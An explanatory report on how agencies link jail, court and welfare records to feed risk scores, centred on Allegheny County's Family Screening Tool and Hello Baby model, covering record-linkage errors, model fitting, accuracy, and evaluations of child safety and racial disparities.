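# Linking criminal justice and welfare records to feed automated decisions

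## Which records are linked, and how do they reach a decision?

Administrative data are records that public agencies keep to run their services rather than to answer research questions. Jails log arrivals and releases, courts file charges and sentences, benefit offices store claims, and schools record absences. Governments in the United States, Britain and elsewhere now link these records across agencies, person by person, and use them to decide whether to investigate a report about a child, whom to house first, or whether to keep paying a benefit. In some places, an official reads the linked record, or a risk score computed from it, and then decides. In others, a match between two files is enough to trigger action.

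An integrated data system is a standing arrangement that joins records about the same people from several agencies. Actionable Intelligence for Social Policy's *Better, Faster, Smarter Government* (2010), a University of Pennsylvania survey of eight American systems, described states, local governments and universities that had each built their own, with no national programme or even published guidance to follow. The survey favours such systems and makes what has become the usual argument for them, that people who use one public programme often use others, while each agency knows only its own part of their lives. Joined records, it argues, let services coordinate and let analysts follow costs from a housing programme into health care within months, for a fraction of the price of a purpose-built study.

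Child protection agencies also link records because they fear missing a warning. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which surrounds Pittsburgh, staff who took calls about possible abuse used to close 27 percent of the highest-risk reports without an investigation, according to *Using Integrated Data to Support Practice*, a set of undated slides from the county's Department of Human Services. The county's own statistical model determined which reports were highest-risk, so the figure shows failure only to the extent that the model ranked them correctly. Benefit offices have a more financial motive. They compare claimants with other agencies' files, such as lists of open warrants, to find fraud and payments that the law forbids.

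### A county warehouse

Most discussions of the subject return to Allegheny County's Data Warehouse. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), its history began in 1997, when the county merged its welfare programmes into one department and wanted a single case-management system for all of them. Carnegie Mellon University students studied the idea and concluded that full integration was impossible. With local business groups, they proposed keeping each programme's software and linking the client records in a central store. Foundations pooled $2.8 million, the consultancy Deloitte built the store, and it opened in 2001. It now costs about $6.5 million a year, including 29 analysts, which is under 1 percent of the department's budget.

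The county's 2024 list has 27 sources. The welfare sources cover child protection allegations, investigations and cases, cash assistance and food benefits, public housing, homelessness services, mental health care, drug treatment, and enrolment and medical care under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The justice sources cover the county jail, pretrial supervision, the courts, and adult and juvenile probation. The list also includes birth certificates, autopsies, earnings, unemployment insurance, and pupil records from thirteen school districts and a charter school group. It is less clear whether police records are included. The 2024 list has no police source, but the department's slides, which date from after November 2018, name the Pittsburgh Bureau of Police and 911 dispatches.

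How people enter each file matters as much as which files are linked. The jail file covers everyone housed in the jail, convicted or not. The drug treatment file covers only publicly funded treatment, so a parent who pays a private clinic does not appear in it. A person with many records may have had a troubled life or may only have relied on public services.

Most partners send new data weekly. Programs extract the records, convert them to a common format and load them. Setting up those programs accounts for about 80 percent of the technical work. The warehouse then gives each client a unique number and treats all records under that number as one person's history, so every later use depends on whether the number was assigned to the right person.

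### Deciding that two records belong to one person

Record linkage means deciding whether records in different files belong to the same person. When two files share a reliable identifier, such as a Social Security number, a computer only needs to look for equal values, but files often lack one. The N.C. Department of Information Technology's *Session Law 2020-47 Report* (2022) found that North Carolina's criminal justice systems often had no common identifier for a person, and the Ministry of Justice's *Data First* (2025), a guide to a British research programme, describes much the same problem in the courts, prisons and probation service in England and Wales.

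One substitute is a rule about which details must agree. To join police criminal histories to school records, the British ministry required, among other combinations, exact agreement on at least three of five details, and it allowed approximate matches on names. Strict rules miss many true matches. Tahamont, Jelveh and colleagues (2023), in *No ground truth?*, used three million charges from Oregon courts, where a court number already showed which records belonged to the same defendant. Only 59.7 percent of the records that belonged together agreed exactly on name and birth date. Most mismatches involved names, which agreed 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 90.7 percent for birth dates.

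The other substitute is probability, in a form that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out in 1969. The computer first cleans the data, for instance by writing every date the same way. It then cuts down the number of comparisons, since two files of 10 million records contain 100 trillion possible pairs. A common method is to compare only records that share something, such as a birth year. For each remaining pair it checks the details one by one, and each detail counts for or against a match according to two probabilities. The first, *m*, is how often the detail agrees when the records really do belong to one person. The second, *u*, is how often it agrees by coincidence. With λ for the share of all pairs that are true matches, the calculation is:

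$$\text{odds of a match} = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\times\frac{m_1}{u_1}\times\frac{m_2}{u_2}\times\cdots$$

The Ministry of Justice's *The Fellegi-Sunter model* gives illustrative values for how often details agree between two records. A birth date agrees in about 98 percent of true matches and, among people whose ages span thirty years, in about 0.01 percent of false ones, so agreement multiplies the odds of a true match by 9,800. Sex agrees by coincidence half the time, so agreement only doubles the odds. The other inputs in this example are invented. If one pair in a million is a true match, and surnames agree in 90 percent of true matches and 0.5 percent of false ones, agreement on surname multiplies the odds by 180. Two records with the same surname, birth date and sex then have odds of about 3.5 to 1, or a 78 percent chance of belonging to one person. If the forenames also agree (90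 percent of true matches against 1 percent of false ones), the chance rises to 99.7 percent. If they differ, it falls to about 26 percent.

The multiplication assumes that the details are independent, but in families they are not. Twins share a surname, a birth date and usually an address, so the formula overstates the likelihood that their records belong to the same person.

Someone must also choose how probable a match must be before records are linked. A lower threshold produces more false matches, which merge different people's records, while a higher one leaves more of the same person's records unlinked. Doidge, Christen and Harron (2021) argue in *Quality assessment in data linkage* that the right balance depends on the purpose. In their examples, a health agency tracing people exposed to an infection should accept some false matches, while one writing to people about a sensitive diagnosis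 should accept almost none. A warehouse that uses one set of links for many purposes cannot adjust the balance for each. Linking software also commonly chains matches. If record A links to B and B to C, all three are assigned to one person even if A and C look quite different, so one false match can merge two people's complete histories.

Nobody knows the exact error rate, because nobody can reliably tell which links are wrong. Agencies usually have staff check a sample of pairs by eye. Gross and Mueller-Smith (2021), in *Modernizing Person-Level Entity Resolution with Biometrically Linked Records*, had a better check, because they used Texas court and prison files in which fingerprints established identity. Compared with the fingerprint matches, human reviewers were too reluctant to declare a match, especially for Hispanic people and women, largely because they gave too much weight to names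 and too little to birth dates. *Causal Secondary Analysis of Linked Data in the Presence of Mismatch Error* (2025) points to a related problem, that names tend to be recorded and compared in ways that suit English ones. Both kinds of error are therefore more common for some groups than for others, and the error rate for some people can be much higher than the average for the whole file.

### What a 1 percent error means

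In an invented example, a data warehouse holds records on 500,000 people, of whom 20,000 have been in the county jail. If bad links attach a stranger's jail record to a random 1 percent of the people, they affect 5,000 people, about 4,800 of whom have never been in jail. The warehouse then shows a jail record for about 24,800 people, and for nearly one in five of them the record belongs entirely to somebody else.

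An agency could also use "a 1 percent false match rate" to mean that 1 percent of its jail links are wrong, in which case about 200 people out of 20,000 are linked to a stranger's record. The two readings differ by a factor of 25, so a reported rate is of little use unless readers know what it is a percentage of.

When a person's records are wrongly linked, a caseworker who opens her file finds a booking that never happened, and a statistical model adds the months to her score. She may not find out. Allegheny County and Britain both have remedies, but they start only after somebody notices the error. Allegheny County lets residents see their own service history through an online portal and says it is improving how its data warehouse "un-matches" people. In Britain, ministry staff can record a manual correction so that the same bad link does not return.

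### Research files, screens and triggers

The harm a false match does depends on where the linked record goes. In Britain's Data First programme, the Ministry of Justice joins records from criminal, family and civil courts, prisons, probation and offender assessments, and replaces names with meaningless numbers. Accredited researchers analyse the files in secure settings and cannot take the data away. The Ministry of Justice's *Data First (Splink)* describes the files as "not integrated into a decision-making process". Researchers can choose among links at high, medium and low confidence to suit their question. A false match here distorts a statistic but does not directly cause anyone to lose a home or a payment.

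The ministry wrote its own free matching software, Splink, for the programme, and the software is now used in daily operations. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* lists the uses. Court staff use Splink to find a defendant's probation records when preparing a case for sentence. In a pilot in Essex, Splink finds the police numbers of people on probation, which go to the police every day to check for new arrests. The method is the same as in the research files, but here the link leads back to a named person.

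In most operational uses, an official reads the linked record on a screen. North Carolina's CJLEADS system combines warrant, jail, court, prison and probation records with the sex offender register for 26,000 criminal justice staff. Allegheny County's equivalent, Client View, shows caseworkers and contracted providers the services a client has received over time. The county's data warehouse also sends them alerts, such as when prosecutors charge a parent. The official may ignore an alert, but the system determines which events trigger one.

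In the most extreme cases, the match itself triggers the action. Rosa Martinez, a disabled former nurse's aide in California, lost her $700 monthly benefit for four months because her name matched that of a woman wanted in Miami on a 1980 drug warrant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$500-million settlement reached in suspension of Social Security benefits*. The wanted woman was eight inches shorter. According to the Center for HIV Law and Policy's *Martinez v. Astrue, Settlement Agreement* (2009), the plaintiffs in her class action alleged that the Social Security Administration stopped payments solely because a name and either a birth date or a Social Security number matched.

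A system is advisory if nothing happens to the person until an official decides to act, and automatic if the consequence follows unless somebody intervenes. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a risk score that call screeners see when a report about a child comes in, is both. It is advisory for most reports, but the highest scores lead to an investigation by default unless a supervisor overrides it. Both labels describe only the last step, after records have been matched. The British ministry says most matching happens automatically in the background, so an official who carefully weighs a linked record may never have looked at the link itself.

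### From linked records to a score

A predictive risk model is a formula, fitted to past cases, that estimates how likely an outcome is in a new case. Its inputs are called predictors, and the outcome it estimates is called its target. The table shows eight invented families. The example formula is far simpler than a real one. It gives a family one point for each month a parent spent in jail last year and two points for each earlier report to child protection.

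| Family | Months in jail | Earlier reports | Score | Child removed within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 14 | Yes |
| B | 5 | 3 | 11 | No |
| C | 0 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| D | 4 | 2 | 8 | No |
| E | 0 | 3 | 6 | No |
| F | 1 | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| G | 2 | 0 | 2 | No |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

The agency cares about harm to children, but no file records that directly, so removal from the home is used as the target, as a proxy (a recorded stand-in) for harm. The proxy is imperfect because agencies miss some harm and remove some children whom they could have left at home. Arrest is an imperfect proxy for crime in the same way.

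AUC measures how well the scores rank the families. It is the chance that a randomly chosen family with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen family without it, so 50 percent is no better than guessing and 100 percent is perfect. Three families here had a child removed and five did not, which gives 15 pairs. The family with the removal scores higher in 11 of them, so the AUC is 73 percent.

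Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases in which the outcome occurs, which is closer to what a family would want to know. If the agency flags every score of 8 or more, it flags families A, B, C and D. Two of the four had a child removed, so the value is 50 percent. The rule misses F. If a false match adds a stranger's five months in jail to the record of the parent in family E, E's score rises from 6 to 11, the agency flags the family, and the value drops to 40 percent.

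The positive predictive value can be far lower than the AUC when the outcome is rare. The rule flagged two thirds of the families with a removal and two fifths of those without. Among 1,000 families of whom 30 will have a child removed, the rule without the false match would flag 20 of those 30 and 388 others. The positive predictive value would then be about 5 percent, while the AUC would still be 73 percent.

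## How does the Allegheny tool turn records into a risk score?

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores reports about children, has run since August 2016 and was still in use in October 2026, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The fullest published account of how the tool works covers Version 2, which the county introduced in November 2018 and replaced the following summer.

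### From the call to the decision

Suppose a teacher calls because a nine-year-old boy keeps coming to school hungry. He lives with his mother, her partner and his fourteen-year-old sister. State staff first sort the report into one of two legal categories. Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate every report of physical or sexual abuse. If a report concerns neglect, truancy, a parent's drug use or another risk of harm, the county may investigate it ("screen in") or close it without an investigation ("screen out"). The teacher's report is in this second category. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) counted about 82 percent of reports from late 2019 onwards in the same category. The tool scores reports in both categories, but staff use the score only when they can choose whether to investigate.

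According to a review of research on the tool (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024), a call screener records the allegation, checks the details with the caller and against official files, and adds the other people in the household. Staff then look for each person in the county's Data Warehouse, and any false match at this step carries through to the score. A missed match makes a person appear to have no history, because Version 2 sets a predictor to zero when the record behind it is missing.

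The screener reads the family's history, then clicks to run the tool. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), a typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes. As of April 2017, about one report in ten produced no score because the warehouse held only basic details, such as age and address, for everyone involved.

The tool computes a score from 1 to 20 for every child in the household, including those the caller didn't describe as victims, and the screener sees only the highest. If the hungry boy scores 11 and his sister 18, the county treats the report as an 18 because of her history, even though the teacher called about him.

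The screener recommends whether to investigate a report, and a supervisor decides. If the supervisor approves an investigation, an investigator from a regional office visits the home, speaks to teachers and relatives, and must finish within 60 days. The investigator may open a case for services, and in serious cases a judge may order the child's removal. Neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. In 2019 the county said it would explore giving the score to managers of investigations because too many high-risk families were still getting no services, but in 2024 it reported that the restriction was still in place.

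Hiding the score from investigators matters because the tool predicts removal. An investigator who saw a score of 20 might push for removal partly because of the number, and the prediction would then help cause the removal it predicted. Hiding the score reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, because a high score still makes an investigation more likely, and most removals follow an investigation.

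Staff have not always followed the sequence. In late 2017, when the hotline was short-staffed and calls were rising, screeners began sorting reports into serious, possibly serious and probably not serious before they ran the tool. Some reports in the last group received high scores a week or two later. The county found out about this partly by luck, and it now monitors how long each report waits for a score.

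### What the number means

Version 2 estimates the chance that a court will order a child's removal from home within two years of the report, assuming that the county investigates. It does not estimate whether the caller's allegation is true or whether the child is in immediate danger. The county's current web page describes the score more loosely, as an estimate of "the likelihood of a child experiencing harm", but removal is an imperfect proxy for harm.

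The county defends training the model on removals by arguing that a judge decides on removal and that parents, children and the county all have lawyers, so the outcome is reasonably independent of the child welfare agency. This is only partly convincing, because the agency's own caseworkers investigate the family and gather much of the evidence the judge sees. The tool's builders, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), concede in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* that a model trained on removals may predict how institutions respond to families instead of the underlying risk to children.

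The score shows where a child's estimated risk ranks among past records. The builders sorted those records by estimated risk and cut the list into twenty equal bands, so a 20 means the child falls in the riskiest 5 percent. An 18 does not mean a 90 percent chance of removal, since even among cases that scored 20, only about 55 percent were followed by a removal within two years.

Showing the highest score in the household also pushes reports up the scale. The scale is built so that 15 percent of children's records score 18 or more, but about 24 percent of reports include at least one such child. If three children had unrelated scores, the chance that at least one reached 18 would be 39 percent. The real effect is smaller because siblings share parents and often histories, but a large family still has more chances to reach 18 than a family with one child.

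### Fitting the formula

Vaithianathan and colleagues began with 82,211 records from April 2010 to July 2014, one for each child in each report, and followed the children until July 2016. They kept only the 45,801 records in which the county had investigated, because children were much less likely to be removed from home as a result of a report that the county had closed without investigating. They used 32,224 of these records to fit the model and the other 13,577 to test it.

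The model is trained only on families whom earlier screeners chose to investigate, but the county uses it to score every reported family. Suppose two families had identical records in 2012, and a screener investigated one because the caller sounded frightened but closed the report on the other. Only the first family is in the training data, so the model may overstate the risk for families like the second. Nobody can check this directly because those families were not investigated.

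Each record came with 451 candidate predictors. These covered the household, the allegation, the child's birth, and any history with child protection, the jail, juvenile probation and mental health services. To choose among them, the builders used LASSO, a form of regression that drops predictors which add too little. LASSO looks for the weights that minimise the following sum:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]\;+\;c\sum_{j=1}^{451}|\beta_j|$$

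$$\text{where}\quad p_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x_{i1}+\cdots+\beta_{451}x_{i,451})}}$$

Here *n* is the number of records, *yᵢ* is 1 if a court removed the child in record *i* and 0 if not, and *pᵢ* is the model's estimate of the chance of removal. The *x* values are the child's predictors and the *β* values are their weights. The first part of the sum measures how badly the estimates fit what happened. The second part adds a penalty, *c*, for every unit of weight. A predictor that improves the fit by less than its penalty gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out of the model, and a higher *c* removes more predictors.

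The developers used cross-validation to set the penalty that limits how many predictors the model keeps. They divided the training records into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. They chose the penalty that gave the best ranking, measured by AUC, which left 126 predictors in the model.

Ordinary regression, which lacks LASSO's penalty, did much worse, with an AUC of 64 percent on the held-back records. With 451 predictors, such a model fits chance patterns in the training data that do not recur. Two methods that combine hundreds of decision trees reached AUCs of 76.3 and 75.8 percent, about the same as LASSO. The builders preferred LASSO because it produces a simple list of weights, which makes faults easier to find when the county's data change.

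### Jail and probation among the predictors

Of the 126 predictors, 13 come from the county jail and 12 from juvenile probation, the supervision that courts order for young offenders. Together they make up a fifth of the list. Some examples, with the names they have in the model:

| Predictor | What it records |
|---|---|
| ACJ_1_PRNT | Months in the county jail in the last year, for parents |
| ACJ_3_PRNT | The same over three years |
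| ACJ_EVERIN_PERP | Whether the alleged perpetrator was ever in the county jail |
| ACJ_NOW_OTH | Whether another person on the report is in jail now |
| JPO_EVERIN_PRNT | Whether a parent was ever on juvenile probation |
| JPO_EVERIN_VICT_SELF | Whether the child being scored was ever on juvenile probation |
| JPO_1_CHLD | Months on juvenile probation in the last year, for other children on the report who are not alleged victims |

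Six of the 25 predictors record whether a person was "ever" in the system. A mother who spent a few months on juvenile probation at 15 still counts as a yes at 35, and will at 45. State rules require the agency to erase an unfounded child protection report after a year and 120 days, after which the tool can no longer use it. The definition of the "ever" predictors sets no such time limit on bookings, including those that did not lead to a conviction.

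One person's history can also affect the score in several ways. In the teacher's report, the sister's time on juvenile probation is a predictor in her own score and, through JPO_1_CHLD, in her brother's. If the mother's partner is listed on the report as both a parent and the alleged perpetrator, his months in jail count under both roles.

The published list does not show each predictor's weight, or even whether it raises or lowers the score, but the county supplies the weights on request. Many of the other predictors are unsurprising, such as the child's age, earlier reports, past stays in foster care and the type of allegation. Less obvious ones include neighbourhood poverty, the mother's education and marital status on the birth certificate, whether Medicaid paid for the birth, whether the call came in the morning, and whether the person had a client number in the warehouse before the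 report. Race is not a predictor. The county tested it and found that it added no accuracy, but acknowledged that other predictors, including criminal history, are correlated with race.

### Two defaults

For most reports, the screener sees the risk score as a number on a bar that runs from green to red. For scores at either end of the scale, Version 2 replaced the number with a message and a default decision.

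The high-risk protocol applies when the highest score is above 17 and the household includes a child of 16 or under. The screener sees "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and the report goes to investigation unless a supervisor overrides the default and gives a written reason. County documents give different age limits. The table of rules in the Version 2 report has "age 16 years or younger", while the on-screen message and the county's 2024 description refer to children under 16. The difference affects only households whose youngest child is 16.

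The low-risk protocol originally made closing a report the default when the highest score was below 11 and every child was at least 12. According to *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024), a screener can investigate such a report without a supervisor's approval, so the low-risk default is easier to override than the high-risk one. The protocol covered only about 4 percent of reports. In October 2019 the county widened it to scores of 12 or less where every child is at least 7.

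Supervisors often override the high-risk default. An earlier edition of Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* told residents that reports with the highest scores "must be investigated". But under Version 1, which called these reports "mandatory screen-ins", supervisors sent 61 percent of them to investigation and closed the rest. They investigated 47 percent of reports with other high scores, 31 percent of those with low scores and 23 percent of those with no score.

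The county says many of the overrides involve older children. A fourteen-year-old with a long history of reports can score very high even when the new allegation is truancy, which may not seem like abuse to the person deciding. The county thinks staff underrate the danger in such cases, and in 2019 it pointed to hospital data showing that high-scoring children are more likely to be hurt. At the time, it was considering stronger measures to bring decisions into line with the scores.

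### How accurate was Version 2?

The tool's AUC on the held-back records was 75.97 percent. It was 74.42 percent for Black children and 77.35 percent for all other children, so the tool ranked risk slightly less accurately for Black children.

In the Version 2 report, the high-risk protocol flagged 23.8 percent of the investigated reports that the builders had held back. Among the flagged reports, 47.6 percent led to the removal of at least one child within two years. The flagged reports accounted for 53.7 percent of all reports that led to a removal.

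Out of 1,000 reports, the protocol therefore flags 238. A removal follows 113 of these (47.6 percent) but not the other 125. Those 113 are 53.7 percent of all reports followed by a removal, so there must be about 211 such reports, and the protocol misses about 98 of them.

| | Removal within two years | No removal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high-risk | 113 | 125 | 238 |
| Not flagged | 98 | 664 | 762 |
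| Total | 211 | 789 | 1,000 |

Children were removed within two years after 47 percent of flagged reports and 13 percent of the others, so the flag helps predict removal. But almost half of the removals happened in families without the flag. The low-risk protocol would have flagged about 41 of the 1,000 reports, three of which led to a removal.

The text of the same report gives slightly different rates from its table: 25 percent of reports flagged, 43 percent of those followed by a removal, and 55 percent of removals caught. At those rates, the protocol flags 250 of every 1,000 reports, of which about 108 lead to a removal and 142 do not, and it misses about 88 that do. The builders do not explain the difference. The overall results are similar, but the share of flags without a removal is 57 percent using the text's rates and 52 percent using the table's.

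These numbers cover only reports that the county had already chosen to investigate, and removals were probably rarer after those it closed without investigating. A flag that was not followed by a removal is not necessarily a mistake, since services may have made removal unnecessary, and removal is only a proxy for harm.

### The check against hospital records

Vaithianathan and colleagues linked the reports to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which treats most children in the county, to test whether the scores tracked harm and not only the agency's own decisions. The link was probabilistic, so it has errors. They then compared children under the high-risk protocol with the other reported children.

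They expressed the comparison as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a hospital visit among high-risk children divided by the odds among the rest. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 20 percent of the other children had an injury visit, a ratio of 1.41 would imply about 26 percent among high-risk children, and a ratio of 1.89 about 32 percent. (The 20 percent is invented for illustration.)

| Hospital visit after the report | All children | Black children | Other children |
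|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The results partly support the tool. Children with high scores went to the hospital with injuries more often, and doctors rather than child protection staff recorded those injuries. The relationship was weaker for Black children on every kind of injury, so a high score was a less useful indicator of their risk of physical harm.

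The builders also tested whether the score predicted cancer, which a score for abuse risk should not do. For all children together, the ratio was close enough to 1 that the difference could be chance, and they concluded that the tool identifies children at risk of abuse-related injuries only. Their table does not fully support this conclusion. Among children who are not Black, the cancer ratio was 1.68, with a margin of error that excludes 1, which is about as large as the ratio for abusive injuries. Cancer is rare and the estimate is rough, but it suggests that something besides abuse, perhaps differences in which families use that hospital, explains part of the pattern. The ratio for abusive injuries is also lower than the ratio for all injuries, when a tool that singled out abuse should show the opposite.

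Another check on the score is whether it tracks deaths and near-deaths, the outcome the county most wants to prevent. Each extra point on the scale went with about 7 more of them per 100,000 records, counting only those that happened more than 50 days after the report. The estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero.

### From Version 1 to the version in use

Version 1 ran from August 2016 to November 2018 and used two models. One predicted whether a child would be removed from home if the county investigated, and the other predicted whether the child would be reported again within two years if it did not. The screener saw the highest score that any child received from either model. The county dropped the second model because a high score could reflect a custody dispute in which relatives repeatedly called about the same thing. The model also tended to overrepresent Black children,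 since racial disproportion is greatest at the reporting stage.

The builders first reported an AUC of 77 to 78 percent for Version 1. They had put some siblings in the training data and others in the test data, so they were partly testing the model on families it had been trained on. The corrected AUC was 70 percent. For Version 2, they kept all the children named in a report together in either the training data or the test data.

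The predictors also changed, often because the data had changed. The county removed records of cash and food benefits because its current feeds no longer matched the historical files, and removed most mental health and drug treatment fields because the definitions of diagnoses had changed. While Version 1 was live, some predictors had become much more or less common than in the data used to set their weights, and analysts had to spot this manually. The county also added birth records and the current allegation. It had left out the allegation because it believed screeners could weigh it themselves, but added it at their request to increase their confidence in the score.

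Version 3 followed in July 2019. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince date further substantial changes to 26 October 2019, when the low-risk protocol also widened. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom built the tool, described Version 3 as the most recent as of April 2024. The county's current page gives no version number, so the county may have revised the tool since. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the scores of the three versions correlate strongly, so the Version 2 figures are a reasonable guide to Version 3, though not measurements of it.

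### Scoring newborns

In September 2020 the county began to score families whom nobody had reported, through Hello Baby, a program that offers voluntary help to parents of newborns. A predictive risk model determines how much help the county offers first. *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado, 2020) describes the model, which runs every week on new birth records, except those of parents who have opted out.

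The builders again used LASSO. They used data on 52,520 births from 2012 to 2015 and kept 59 of 459 candidate predictors. The model predicts whether a child will be removed from home before their third birthday, which happened to 18 children in every 1,000. Most of the predictors come from birth certificates, child protection files, criminal courts and homelessness services. Some cover the parents' own childhoods. For example, the model counts reports made about the mother when she was a child, including those the agency closed without an investigation.

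The November 2020 list has eleven predictors from court records but none from jail or juvenile probation records, though both were candidates. This is probably because LASSO penalizes added predictors, and most people who go to jail also have a court case, so the jail record adds too little to outweigh the penalty.

The builders say they used only "universal" records, ones that cover rich and poor families alike, so they excluded mental health treatment, which the warehouse records only when public insurance pays. But the final list includes time in public housing, which only poorer families can get, and two birth certificate items that depend closely on income: private insurance and food aid during pregnancy.

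The Hello Baby model's AUC was 92.4 percent on births held back from training, and the screening tool's was 76 percent. The figures are not comparable because the screening tool ranks only families who have come to the agency's attention, while Hello Baby ranks every newborn, including many whose parents have little or no history with the county. The 5 percent of newborns with the highest estimates go into a Priority group, and a social worker and a family engagement specialist contact their families. About a quarter go into a middle group, whose families are contacted by staff from neighbourhood family centres. Families of the remaining 70 percent can use a website and a telephone line.

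Out of 1,000 newborns, the Priority group contains 50, of whom about 10 are later removed from their families. Eight or nine removals happen among the other 950, nearly all in the middle group. Four out of five Priority families would therefore keep their children in any case, because removal is so rare among newborns that even a tool with a very high AUC flags mostly families who won't experience it. This matters less than it would if the score triggered an investigation, since the immediate consequence is an offer of help that parents can refuse. Courts removed about 25 percent of the White children in the Priority group and 16 percent of the others, although both had similar rates of a broader set of problems, such as homelessness, a child protection case or a mother's jail booking.

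Family centres and the charity that serves the Priority group receive each family's contact details and assigned group, but not its risk estimate. In 2020 the county promised never to use the model's output in child protection decisions. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Fiscal Year 2026-27 Needs-Based Plan & Budget* (2025) reports that Hello Baby reached the whole county by the 2022–23 budget year. In 2024–25 it enrolled 1,830 high-risk families, which brought the number of active families to 3,166.

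## Do the scores protect children, and do they widen racial gaps?

An accurate score protects children only if staff make better decisions with it than without it. Allegheny County gave its tool to every screener at once in August 2016, so evaluators compare the years before and after, and any other changes over those years can distort the comparison. Northampton County and two Colorado counties instead ran trials that randomised when staff saw a score. In all four counties the score advises staff, although Allegheny also makes investigation the default for the highest scores.

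Racial gaps exist before a screening tool scores a report. Black children in the United States are 88 percent more likely than white children to face an investigation and more than twice as likely to enter foster care by age 18, according to research that Rittenhouse and colleagues cite. In Allegheny County, 13.5 percent of residents are Black, but more than half of all reports involve a Black child. A screening tool can influence how staff respond to a report, but not whom people report.

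### Allegheny before and after the tool

The county commissioned two evaluations from Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University. The earlier one, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), compared about 31,000 children from the 19 months before the launch with about 34,000 from December 2016 to May 2018. It covered only reports that screeners are free to close. A decision to investigate counted as accurate if the investigator took further action or if somebody reported the child again within 60 days, and a decision to close a report counted as accurate if no new report followed in that time.

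By this measure, screeners correctly chose about 24 more children for investigation each month, out of the 1,600 to 1,900 reported. Almost all of the 24 were white. Accuracy for Black children rose at first, but the gain later shrank and was no longer significant. Screeners also wrongly closed reports on about 11 more children a month, roughly two thirds of them Black, though an increase that small could be due to chance. Among the 11 screeners who had handled many calls in both periods, decisions did not become significantly more consistent.

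These gains are modest, and they reflect agreement between screeners and investigators more than child safety. The agency's own investigators decide whether to take "further action," so a rise in accuracy shows that they more often agreed with screeners' decisions to investigate. The comparison is also harder to interpret because the county changed its home visit rule when it launched the tool. The old rule required a preliminary visit for families with a child under 7, and the new one only for families with a child under 4. Decisions to close reports became less accurate mainly for children aged 4 to 6, who had just lost the visit.

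For the 2023 evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared the same starting period with October 2019 to March 2021, when a later version of the tool was running. They also calculated the scores the later version would have given the earlier children, which shows how much screening decisions changed.

| Risk group | Investigated before the tool | Investigated with the later version |
|---|---|---|
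| Low-risk protocol | 31% | 19% |
| Low | 36% | 27% |
| Medium | 47% | 40% |
| High | 52% | 53% |
| High-risk protocol | 51% | 82% |

Before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated the families that the model ranks as riskiest hardly more often than those in the middle. Afterwards, they investigated four in five of the riskiest families. The total number of investigations barely changed, and the share of children whose reports led to one rose by 2 percentage points after adjustment for differences between the two groups of children. The county achieved its aim of directing the same effort to different families.

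It is harder to tell whether children were safer as a result. The share of children whom courts removed within 180 days of an investigation fell by a third, a drop of 2.7 percentage points after adjustment. But it also fell by a third, or 1.5 points, for abuse reports that the county must investigate whatever the score. If the cause of that second fall cut every removal rate by the same proportion, the tool explains none of the 2.7-point drop. If it cut every rate by the same number of points, the tool could account for the other 1.2 points. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince could not settle this, and the pandemic covered about 12 of the 17 months in their later period.

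The Allegheny County Department of Human Services presented the result more favourably in its 2023 summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The summary described the fall in removals after compulsory investigations as smaller and not statistically significant. The significance figure it cited comes from the raw comparison, in which those removals rose slightly, from 4.2 to 4.3 percent.

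The better evidence on safety concerns the reports that screeners closed. If the tool had led them to dismiss dangerous cases, those children should have been in worse trouble when they were reported again. Instead, the chance that a new report within 180 days ended in an open case fell by 2.7 percentage points, or 41 percent, and there was no similar fall after compulsory investigations. This is reassuring, but the measure can miss children in danger. A family with a low score today will probably have a low score when somebody calls again next month, so staff are likely to close the second report too, without investigating.

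### Racial gaps before and after

Rittenhouse and colleagues did the most detailed work on race, using 79,725 reports from 2010 to September 2019. Two of the three authors, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, disclose that they built the tool under contract to the county and still work with it. The county did not commission the study. The *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management* published it in July 2026 with the same main estimates as the 2024 draft.

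They compare the gap between Black and white families before and after the tool was introduced, and attribute the change to the tool. This works if the two groups' rates would have changed in parallel without it, as they roughly did before 2016. Before the tool, staff investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often than reports involving white children. The gap then shrank by 3.3 points, or 31 percent. Some of the original gap reflects differences between the reports. Among reports with similar allegations, families and scores, the gap was 6.4 points, and it shrank by 3.1 points, or 48 percent.

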